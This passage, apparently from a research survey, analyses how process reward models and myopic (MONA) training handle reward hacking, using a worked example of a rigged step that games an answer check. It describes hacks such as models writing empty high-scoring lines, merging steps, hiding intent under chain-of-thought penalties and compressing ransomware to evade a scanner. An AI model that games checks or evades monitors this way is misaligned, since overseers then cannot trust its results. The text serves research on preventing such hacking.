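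The same paper shows that a dataset with only total rewards can yield usable step rewards. A developer fits a model so that its step scores add up to each trajectory's known total, then trains on those scores. If the data cover the relevant situations well enough, this works nearly as well as having true step rewards. The final outcome therefore still influences training after it is divided into steps.

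### PRMs trained only on complete solutions

*Implicit PRMs* avoid roll-outs by comparing the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. In PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, every token earns

β log [π_φ(token) / π_ref(token)]

Here π_φ is the model acting as the PRM, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the scale. Each probability depends on the text before the token. With β at 0.1, a token earns about 0.07 if the PRM gives it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.07 if the PRM gives it half. The training data show only whether each response succeeded, with no labels for individual tokens.

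*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to agents that act over several turns. Its method, iStar, gives one reward to each turn and uses the previous version of the agent as the reference model. In every round of training, the agent attempts a task several times and an outcome check divides the attempts into successes and failures. The PRM then learns to assign the successful attempts a higher probability, relative to the reference model, than the failed ones.

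Suppose a group of eight attempts at the running example has four that begin with the honest lemma and four that begin with the rigged simplification. Two of the lemma attempts succeed, and all four of the simplification attempts do. There are 12 ways to pair a success with a failure. In eight of them, the successful solution uses the simplification and the failed one uses the lemma, and in the other four, both use the lemma. The simplification never appears in a failed solution, so the PRM learns to give it a higher reward than the lemma.

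The way iStar assigns credit makes it a particularly clear case. For the part of the credit that comes from the PRM, each turn gets only its own normalized reward, so this part meets the horizon condition. It fails the source condition, because the PRM learned which turns to reward from how trajectories ended. The PRM also trains alongside the agent on new attempts, so its labels are always being refreshed. (iStar adds a separate reward for the result of the whole trajectory, as PRIME also does.)

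On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an agent trained with iStar completed 86.5% of tasks, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm without iStar and 81.5% for PRIME. Liu and colleagues also used iStar for simulated social conversations, counting an attempt as successful if its goal-completion score was above 6 out of 10. An early remark that manipulates the other party could later raise that score, and iStar would then learn to reward the remark itself.

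*The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues that neither approach bases a step's credit on whether that step is correct. Implicit PRMs spread the result over all the steps, while a roll-out score reflects how well later steps go. The paper's alternative still learns from final answers alone, but assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is. It combines the predicted error at each step into one prediction for the solution, giving the most weight to the steps with the highest predicted error.

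This probably gives the honest lemma a fairer score. The lemma appears in some solutions with correct answers, and every step of those solutions has to count as correct, so the PRM learns to attribute the failures to step 2. But the rigged simplification also appears in solutions that pass the answer check, so it counts as correct. As with hard roll-out labels, the two steps get roughly equal scores, and the PRM learns nothing that would discourage the hack.

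Zhang and colleagues deliberately tie step rewards to the outcome. Their PRM estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the correct answer unreachable, given that the earlier steps haven't. The reward for the step is log(1 − h(t)), and the rewards for a solution add up to the log of its estimated chance of being correct. The construction uses potential-based shaping, which adds step rewards without changing which policy is optimal.

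They did this to reduce reward hacking. In their experiments, other PRMs' rewards kept rising as accuracy fell, while training with theirs stayed more stable. This is a serious argument for outcome-based labels. A step that merely sounds good gets little reward if it doesn't lead to right answers, so the outcome corrects some of a PRM's mistakes. But the correction is only as good as the outcome check. In competition mathematics, where a reference answer is hard to fake, outcome-based labels may well prevent more hacking than they cause. MONA is meant for tasks where a capable model could influence the check or satisfy it for the wrong reasons.

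### What human annotators knew

Human labels come much closer to meeting the source condition, although final answers influenced both of the best-known datasets. One of these, PRM800K, contains the step labels used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues gave its annotators the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution. They thought the answer would help annotators resolve their own misunderstandings, but that a worked solution might bias them towards one method.

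A step counted as neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Judging progress requires predicting whether a step will help reach the solution, so these labels include something like MONA's approval.

Annotators can know the right answer without breaking the source condition, because the answer doesn't depend on what the model writes next. But knowing it could make them lenient. An annotator who knows that the minimum lies where a equals b might accept the false symmetry argument because it leads to that answer.

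Outcomes more directly affected which solutions people labelled. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, annotators compared alternative next steps as the solution developed. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the team mostly selected those with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The team did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In a smaller experiment, a similar selection method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

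As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in the first. This selection can change what the PRM learns about a *type* of step, even though it doesn't change the label a person gives to a particular step. If symmetry arguments are sound half the time, and the sound ones usually lead to right answers, then selecting solutions with wrong answers leaves mostly unsound symmetry arguments. The PRM then learns to score symmetry arguments lower than it should.

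Because of this selection, annotators also saw few solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, as a successful hack of the answer check would. PRM800K's labels therefore contain little outcome information, but the dataset may also contain little evidence about the steps that matter most for reward hacking.

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the full reference solution from GSM8K and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. This included any step after which the correct solution could not be reached "without undoing that step". This criterion resembles the definition behind roll-out labels, but the annotator judges what is possible without observing what a model does next. A false symmetry claim would count as a mistake because it is incorrect, even if every completion from there reached the right final answer.

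### Judgements by other models and by proof checkers

A language model can judge steps in place of a human annotator, and the information it gets matters as much as it would for a human. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For each step of an agent's attempt, Jev estimated the probability that the step had made progress, given the task and everything earlier in the log. It needed no step labels or further training.

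The credit for a step is its score minus an average, divided by the spread of the scores. Fan and colleagues describe this as a policy gradient with a discount of zero, so this part of the training meets the horizon condition. They add this credit to an ordinary outcome-based advantage. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, this raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those used for training.

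But the judge reads the log of the whole attempt, and the last line shows whether the attempt succeeded. Telling the judge to consider earlier events doesn't stop it from seeing the later ones. So although this setup looks much like MONA, it fails the source condition.

Fan and colleagues checked whether the step scores just reflected the final outcome. On ALFWorld, the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than success or failure did, and actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed attempts. So the outcome seems to have little effect on the scores on average, but it could still have a larger effect on the few steps that matter. A set-up step might look pointless in a failed attempt and clever in a successful one, even if the scores for most steps stay the same.

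In principle, the developer can fix this by cutting the log off after the step being labeled (or after the immediate response to it) and removing the result. This would take a separate request for each step, whereas Fan and colleagues could score a whole attempt in one request. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains models to intervene when an agent is about to do something unsafe, uses labels of this kind. GPT-5.6 proposes a label from the part of the history visible at that step, and a separate model checks the label against the same part. An automatic filter then rejects any label that refers to future events.

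Proof checkers test a step without predicting anything. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labels logical steps with Z3, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a written proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and labels the step by whether the check succeeds. In the running example, a faithful translation of the symmetry claim would fail because the expression isn't symmetric, while the lemma would pass. Training on each step's own label would then favour the lemma by a wide margin.

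These labels have different weaknesses. In one of *LeanPRM*'s examples, a sound step fails because the translation uses a library theorem in a form that Lean doesn't accept. A valid step can also be useless, so checking validity can't replace judging progress. And most tasks people give to agents have no formal version to check.

### MONA's ranking of approval methods

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe, assuming that training optimizes the reward well. They used the second method in their main experiments. They cite the frozen roll-outs in the loan task as an example of how the fourth can fail. The table adds the PRM labels that most closely match each method.

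| Rank | How the overseer decides on approval | Closest PRM labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves steps that would help them | Uesato and colleagues' human labels |
| 2 | Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next | PRM800K's human labels |
| 3 | Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | A strong model that sees only the steps so far, as in *StepSafe* |
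| 4 | Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Roll-out labels from a frozen completer, as in *Math-Shepherd* |
| 5 | Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and uses the result | Roll-out or advantage labels that the developer refreshes with the current policy |
| 6 | Watches the real trajectory to its end and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning | Implicit PRMs that keep learning from the agent's own results, as in iStar |

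Fan and colleagues' judge falls between the third and sixth rows. It would belong in the third if it were given only the steps so far, but it is also given the result, which moves it closer to the sixth. Proof checkers are outside the ranking because they don't estimate future usefulness.

*Math-Shepherd* is also somewhat less safe than its row suggests. The fourth method protects against hacks that the overseer would be very unlikely to carry out. A person finishing the solution might notice that the symmetry claim is false and refuse to build on it, while a small completer will usually continue from the text it receives.

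With the fifth method, unlike the sixth, the agent normally can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. This advantage disappears in a pure chain of thought, where only the text changes between steps, so sampling another completion reproduces the real situation exactly. Farquhar and colleagues note that a perfect simulator creates incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. For PRMs that score written reasoning, refreshed roll-out labels therefore offer almost no more protection than training on the final answer.

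## Combining step rewards with a final-answer reward

Developers often add a final-answer reward even when the step labels contain no outcome information, mainly because they trust a rule-based answer check more than a PRM. *VeriGate* (2026) describes its central problem as adding process supervision without losing the reliability of outcome rewards, which are hard to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy".

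### How common mixing is

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that developers often combine step rewards with a final-answer reward. In their table of process-based training methods, they label six as hybrids, for tasks such as mathematics, code generation and database queries. This count is too low because they list PRIME under process-level training, although it also rewards correct outcomes. iStar, Gao and colleagues' Delta runs, and Fan and colleagues' judge, all described earlier, also used an outcome reward.

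The best-known exception is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers dropped PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's predecessor, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The team used no outcome-based or process-based neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training.

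The paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline.

The team still found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding search, and they caution that their failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work. They give no figures for the PRM runs, so it is hard to tell which kind of credit assignment failed.

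R1's developers did reward the chain of thought for its share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. For general questions, they also used reward models trained on preferences and safety labels, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

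Among later open recipes, *T1* (2026) trains an agent to work in a computer terminal and rewards it for the number of automatic checks its finished work passes. The paper calls this a "Dense Process Reward", but it is a detailed outcome reward because it depends only on the end result. *Orchard* (2026) adds a language model's judgement of the agent's working habits to the outcome reward. The judge gives credit for habits such as writing tests that reproduce a bug, but it produces one score for the whole trajectory, not one for each step.

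*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, calls step-aware rewards a promising direction and describes PRIME as a way to reduce reward hacking. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than outcome-based models for selecting solutions, but that the advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better.

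### Four ways to mix the rewards

The simplest method is a weighted sum. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with

R = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

where the process reward is the share of steps that are correct. The paper tests λ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The averaging baseline in *Save the Good Prefix* has the same form. Both methods reduce a response to one number, so training with GRPO gives every step the same credit.

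*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME calculates separate advantages from the PRM's rewards and the outcome reward before adding them. Each advantage uses a *leave-one-out* baseline, which is the average reward for the other responses to the same problem. If six of eight responses are right, a right one gets an outcome advantage of 1 − 5/7 = 0.29 and a wrong one gets 0 − 6/7 = −0.86. Every token in the response receives this outcome advantage in addition to its process advantage. PURE's mixed variant also uses leave-one-out baselines.

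A third method is a gate, which pays the process reward only if the answer is correct. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), the reward in the second stage of training is

R = process quality if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

*ReCode* (2025) takes a similar approach for programs, rewarding good reasoning only if the code works. Without this condition, a model could raise its reward by producing reasoning that the reward model scores highly but that doesn't lead to working code. When every response in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal because all the rewards are equal, but *ReCode* still provides one through differences in reasoning quality.

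In the last method, the developer starts with both rewards and reduces the weight on the process reward to zero over time, so that training ends on the outcome reward alone. A study of video-editing agents, discussed below, tested this method.

### The outcome weight at which the hack wins

In the running example, the honest lemma scores 0.8 and leads to a passing answer half the time, while the rigged simplification scores 0.7 and always does. Suppose training credits each step with its own score, as MONA requires, but also credits every step with an outcome reward of weight w. The average credit for step 1 is

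honest lemma: 0.8 + 0.5w

rigged simplification: 0.7 + w

The simplification gets the higher combined reward once w exceeds 0.2. This threshold is the difference in step scores divided by the difference in pass rates, here 0.1/0.5.

To give a sense of scale, the table applies the weights of the three mixes from *Reward Granularity in RLVR* to this example, but it uses each step's own score as the process reward.

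| Process weight / outcome weight | Equivalent w | Credit to honest lemma | Credit to rigged simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Only the first mix favours the lemma. The paper's actual rule averages over all the steps, so even that mix could favour the simplification, because the simplification's second step scores so well.

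The threshold also depends on how hard the problem is. If the lemma led to a passing answer 90% of the time, w could be as high as 1 before the simplification earned more reward. If the lemma led to one only 5% of the time, the threshold would be about 0.11. A fixed outcome weight therefore protects least on hard problems, where honest work seldom succeeds and a shortcut adds the most reward.

Developers who tune the mix for performance may well end up above the threshold. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests five fixed mixes of whole-episode and step-level credit on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. An even split did best, completing 93.05% of tasks. Varying the mix from step to step raised this to 96.88%, with an average weight of roughly 0.75 on the step-level credit. If the step-level credit were each step's own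 score, the even split would correspond to a w of 1 and the varying mix to a w of about 0.33. The experiment measured task success but not hacking.

Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the process term a weight of 1. With those weights, even a perfect PRM couldn't help. If it had scored the lemma 1 and the simplification 0, the simplification would still have received more reward, 5 compared with 3.5.

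### Penalties and gates

A developer might instead penalize steps that look like part of an exploit. The model will still learn the exploit if the outcome reward outweighs the penalty. With w at 1, the simplification leads 1.7 to 1.3, so the penalty must be above 0.4. If the grader detects the rigging only 30% of the time, the penalty must be above 1.33. With w at 5 and the original scores, it must be above 2.4 even if the grader always detects the rigging.

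The model can also learn a version of the exploit that the grader doesn't penalize, as the ordinary agents in the loan task did when they conveyed nationality through tone. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing signs of misbehaviour in a chain of thought prevents some misbehaviour but can also teach a model to hide its intent.

With a myopic penalty, training credits step 1 only with its own score, so the final-answer reward can't offset the penalty. Any penalty that leaves the simplification's score below the lemma's is therefore enough.

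Gates look safer than weighted sums because good-looking steps can't make up for a wrong answer. But they break the source condition, since the reward for step 1 now depends on whether the final answer passes. Even if training credited each step only with its own gated score, the averages would be

honest lemma: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

rigged simplification: 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70

Even if the PRM treated the simplification as suspect and cut its score to 0.45, the simplification would still win. Without the gate, the lemma would win by 0.8 to 0.45. The gate prevents the PRM from rewarding honest work that fails the check, which a developer would want to reward if the check were flawed.

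A strict enough process reward can offset this. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, uses the formula

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

Here "steps" measures how well the response matches reference steps, and "consistency" checks that the last result agrees with the stated answer. A hack that always passes the answer check but matches none of the reference steps earns 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. A perfect honest solution earns about 1.21, and an honest attempt with a wrong answer earns 0.10. The honest approach therefore earns more on average if it succeeds more than about 22% of the time. This protection depends on reference steps, which developers don't have for most open-ended tasks.

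PROF, another hybrid in Liu and colleagues' survey, uses the PRM to choose training examples, not to compute the reward. It keeps right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low step scores. The rigged solution has a passing answer and an average step score of 0.85, so it is the kind of example PROF keeps.

### Crediting the outcome only to the final step

An outcome reward meets the horizon condition if only the final step receives it, as in MONA or in MT-GRPO with α at 0. In the running example, step 1 then gets 0.8 for the lemma and 0.7 for the simplification, regardless of w. The outcome reward affects only what the model learns to do at step 2.

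This arrangement is easy to confuse with putting the reward on the last token, which is common and doesn't have the same effect by itself. *T1* places its reward on the final token, but a critic distributes the credit over the whole task. In the *Save the Good Prefix* baseline, GRPO likewise spreads the last-token reward over the entire response.

If the model happens to write the rigged simplification, the outcome reward still reinforces the easy substitution in step 2. Final-step credit also can't correct a PRM that misjudges early steps, and making that correction is one of the main reasons developers add an outcome reward.

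### Potential-based shaping

Much of the research on mixing tries to prevent the PRM from distracting the model from right answers. Potential-based shaping, an older idea in reinforcement learning, does this by giving every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step that leads from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, as later scores do under Delta. If the potential is zero at the end of every solution, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start), which is the same whatever the model does. They can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal.

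Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.8 after the honest lemma, 0.7 after the rigged simplification and 0 at the end.

| | Extra reward, step 1 | Extra reward, step 2 | Average outcome reward | Total credit to step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rigged simplification | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The PRM's higher score for the lemma cancels out, leaving only the outcome. If training credited step 1 only with its own extra reward, the lemma would score higher, 0.8 to 0.7. Shaping is guaranteed to be neutral only if training also credits earlier steps with later rewards, which breaks the horizon condition.

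*Learning to Present* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that makes slides over 30 or more actions. The reward for each action is the change in a score for the presentation's overall quality. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. The agent gets feedback at every step, but the best strategy is still whatever produces the highest final score, including any trick that raises the score without improving the presentation.

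Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two shaping methods to PRMs. The simpler one, GRM, subtracts the average PRM score for the whole solution from each step's score:

adjusted score = step score − average step score

The adjusted scores for a solution always add up to zero, so its total reward equals the outcome reward. The other method, ADOPS, lowers the process rewards of wrong solutions and raises those of correct ones, but only enough to keep the correct ones scoring higher.

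The team analysed about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions to see whether PRM rewards create an incentive to hack. Each line of reasoning had a label of 1 or −1. The team added these labels to the outcome reward and found the highest total for each question.

| Process reward added to the outcome | Right answers below the highest total | Wrong answers at the highest total |
|---|---|---|
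| Original labels | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all the solutions. The 44.8% probably overstates the problem, because a right answer can fall below the highest total just by having fewer good lines than another right answer. The wrong answers with the highest totals are clearer evidence that a model could gain reward by writing steps that the PRM scores highly. The percentages for GRM are zero because only the outcome reward is left in the total. Forbes and colleagues didn't train a model with either method, so the analysis shows which solutions would score highest under each method but not what a model would learn.

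The proof guarantees that the PRM can't override the outcome reward. This doesn't prevent exploits of the outcome reward, and it can stop the PRM from preventing them. If the rigged simplification always passes the answer check, GRM rewards it as a correct answer. The solution's total reward would be 1 even if the PRM detected the false premise and scored every line 0.

A developer also can't make GRM safe by crediting each step only with its own adjusted score. The average includes later steps' scores, so the source condition fails. An early step would get a higher adjusted score if later steps scored badly.

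Shaping suits a developer who trusts the answer check and doubts the PRM, because it doesn't change which policy scores best on the check. For the same reason, it can't help a developer who doubts the check and needs training that can favour a step even when it makes a passing answer less likely.

### Decaying the process weight in video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, show why developers worry about the PRM. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using 716 tasks drawn from real films. The agent inspects footage with tools, makes edits and submits a result. Some tasks take more than 60 turns.

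Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn from the history so far and the tool's response. The credit for turn t was

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage for turn t

The process reward is close to MONA. Each turn gets only its own process score, and the judge sees nothing later than the turn's immediate result, an exception Rohin Shah thought safe. But every turn also gets the outcome reward, so the training as a whole does not meet the horizon condition.

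One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, decayed weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

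With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept inspecting footage and often ran out of budget before submitting anything. This looks like a single-step hack repeated many times. One more inspection seems reasonable on its own, and the process term doesn't account for the budget each inspection takes from later turns. The outcome term does, but evidently not strongly enough to stop the agent from inspecting too much.

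Decaying the weight kept much of the benefit of the early process rewards and mostly fixed the problem. However, Zhao and colleagues chose when to start the decay after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, which they could see because they had an outcome score they trusted. The large gain on the longest tasks also calls for some caution, because language model judges supply the whole score for those tasks in both training and evaluation. An agent that had learned to exploit the outcome judge would score well in both.

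For outcome exploits, the decay works in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the running example under this study's credit rule, four with the honest lemma and four with the rigged simplification, and the usual two and four of them pass. After normalization, the average credit for step 1 is

honest lemma: −0.54 + 0.94λ

rigged simplification: 0.54 − 0.94λ

With λ at 0.5, the simplification scores slightly higher than the lemma, at 0.07 versus −0.07. The lemma would score higher if λ were above about 0.58. Once λ decays to zero, the simplification scores 0.54 and the lemma −0.54, because the only part of the reward that favoured the lemma is gone.

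## Failures the guarantee does not cover

When a developer meets both the horizon condition and the source condition, training gives the model no incentive to influence later scores. The model can still learn to exploit the grader within a single step, and can still end up with a multi-step hack that training gave it no incentive to find.

### Weak graders

Several studies from 2026 suggest that PRMs are easy to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high school students. PRM scores were the only reward.

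| PRM that supplied the reward | Reward | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." |

The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs. The evidence of hacking is that the reward rose so far while accuracy stayed near zero. The low accuracy alone isn't surprising, because a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems.

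The team rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork run had taught it. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the original model's solutions averaged 0.246. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better mathematics either, because accuracy on the training problems improved so little.

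Neither run tested myopic training, because each response earned one score for the whole trajectory. Skywork used the last step's score and Qwen used the lowest step score, so in MONA's terms the whole response was a single step. The Qwen hack would probably survive myopic training anyway. A one-line response has only one step score, so the PRM must have given that empty opening line about 1.0 by itself. It is less clear whether the Skywork hack would survive, because earlier lines may have raised the last line's score.

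Tiwari and colleagues also edited existing solutions to test which changes the PRMs detected. One edit inserted an unfounded assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20. The rigged simplification in the running example does something similar. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM lowered its score by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen PRM lowered its score by 0.78 on average but still failed to detect many of the insertions.

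In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added redundant steps to solutions or reordered steps that did not depend on one another. Neither change should affect a PRM's score. They then measured how well the scores still correlated with correct answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Grader | Correlation before | With redundant steps | With reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
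| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, asked to judge the solution | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A fifth PRM barely tracked correctness even before the changes. The general-purpose model in the last row started lower than the four PRMs in the table but was much steadier. However, Shihab and colleagues caution against concluding that such judges are better in practice.

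Redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Shihab and colleagues derive when this happens for a PRM that averages its step scores. Adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the average by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps)

Adding two restatements that average 0.9 to four real steps that average 0.7 raises the solution's average score by about 0.07. Myopic training doesn't use this average, but it can still favour restatements, because a restatement scored 0.9 gets more reward than a real step scored 0.7 at the same point in the solution. The study did not train a model on any of these scores, so it shows where PRMs are weak, but not how quickly a model would learn to exploit the weakness.

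PRMs may be weaker still on the long, self-questioning output of reasoning models. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used PRMs to guide seven language models as they solved problems. The PRMs helped ordinary mathematical models but not reasoning models, which they sometimes made worse. The team also found that 80% of the internal features the Qwen PRM uses on reasoning text responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation. The study tested guidance rather than training, but it suggests that a developer cannot assume a PRM will work on a model whose writing differs from the PRM's training data.

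A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post asked whether a MONA agent would learn to fool its judges. Rohin Shah replied that, for a weak agent, an overseer's mistakes would mostly cause inefficiency. An overseer who wrongly approved a click on a link would next approve going back and, seeing the history, wouldn't immediately repeat the mistake. This is a good answer for occasional lapses, but PRM errors are often systematic. If a PRM gives full marks to an empty opening line, it will keep doing so, and training will keep reinforcing empty opening lines.

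Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and less ability to affect the world, so single-step hacks will more often produce useless behaviour than dangerous behaviour. The Qwen run fits this prediction well. The Skywork run is more worrying because elaborate but wrong reasoning could persuade a reader.

### Step size and step boundaries

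This argument assumes that steps are small. If a single step can contain a whole exploit, the myopic guarantee still holds but doesn't prevent the exploit, because the exploit doesn't depend on any later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues say that a step should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm by itself. They admit that the second limit is hard to find for a strongly superhuman system and might require very short steps.

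In one hypothetical case from the MONA paper, a developer trains an agent to make money with a computer, and the agent discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner checks outgoing code and penalizes anything malicious. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, so training doesn't teach the agent to do it.

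That conclusion depends on where the steps end. If compressing and sending are separate steps, only the sending step benefits from avoiding the scanner's penalty. If the agent does both in one step, compressing raises that step's score, and myopic training reinforces it.

Large steps are sometimes more practical. For a fairly weak agent that uses a computer, Shah suggested letting each step contain perhaps 100 basic actions instead of a single click. That may be sensible for such an agent, but a more capable one could do a lot with 100 actions. Treating each tool call as one step is also unreliable, because a model that can run scripts can put a long sequence of actions into one call.

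A chain of thought adds a problem because the model may decide where its steps end. PURE's model learned to leave out blank lines and write everything as one step. In the running example, suppose the model can merge its two steps, and the grader gives the merged step the average of their scores.

| What the model writes as its first step | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest lemma | 0.80 |
| Rigged simplification | 0.70 |
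| Honest lemma and the rest of the solution | 0.65 |
| Rigged simplification and the rest of the solution | 0.85 |

Myopic training favours the honest lemma when the step boundaries are fixed, but if the model controls the boundaries, training favours writing the rigged solution as one step. This turns the multi-step hack into a single-step hack. The training still meets both of the guarantee's conditions, because there is no later step whose score could affect the reward for that step.

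A commenter in the same thread proposed that when people rate chains of thought to train a judge, they should penalize leaps they don't understand, even correct ones, and prefer a series of steps that each make sense. This is a partial remedy, since it would discourage large merged steps if the judge learned to recognize them.

### Hacks reached by accident

According to the appendix "No Guarantees" in the MONA paper, even with small steps and perfect optimization, a myopic agent can happen to take a step that scores well immediately and also sets up a later hack.

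Farquhar and colleagues begin with a small counterexample to the idea that looking further ahead always produces a higher return. An agent makes one choice, between an upper path and a lower path, and then collects three rewards. An agent that considers only the first reward takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that considers the first two takes the lower path and ends with −91. These invented rewards reproduce the paper's totals:

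| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and goes up, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and goes down. An agent that considered all three rewards would go up.

The counterexample contains no hack, but it could easily include one. If the reward of 100 came from tricking a sensor, the most short-sighted agent would end up tricking it and the slightly more far-sighted agent would not. So a shorter horizon doesn't always reduce hacking, although it did in the paper's grid world.

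With an intermediate horizon, a reward can indirectly influence a step that gets no credit from it. Suppose training credits each step with its own reward and the next one. The third reward then counts towards step 2 but not step 1. It shapes how the model behaves at step 2, and that behaviour affects the second reward, which does count towards step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than ordinary training but say that its effects are hard to predict.

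They also think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than hacks an agent finds by optimizing for them. Long hacks that look good but are bad are hard to find, so a myopic agent seems very unlikely to come across one without planning. This is plausible when the score for a set-up step is unrelated to how well it sets up the hack.

PRM errors may be correlated across steps. Suppose a PRM favours text that looks simple and fluent. It may then score both a rigged simplification and the easy steps that follow too highly. The simplification would get the highest score at step 1 without any credit from step 2, and the same pair of errors would recur across many problems. The studies of PRM weaknesses make this a realistic concern, though none of them measured how often a step that wrongly scores well also makes later steps score well.

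### Shared weights and selection between runs

The proof of Theorem 3.1 holds the model's later behaviour fixed, but a language model uses the same weights for every step, so an update based on step 20 can change what it writes in step 1.

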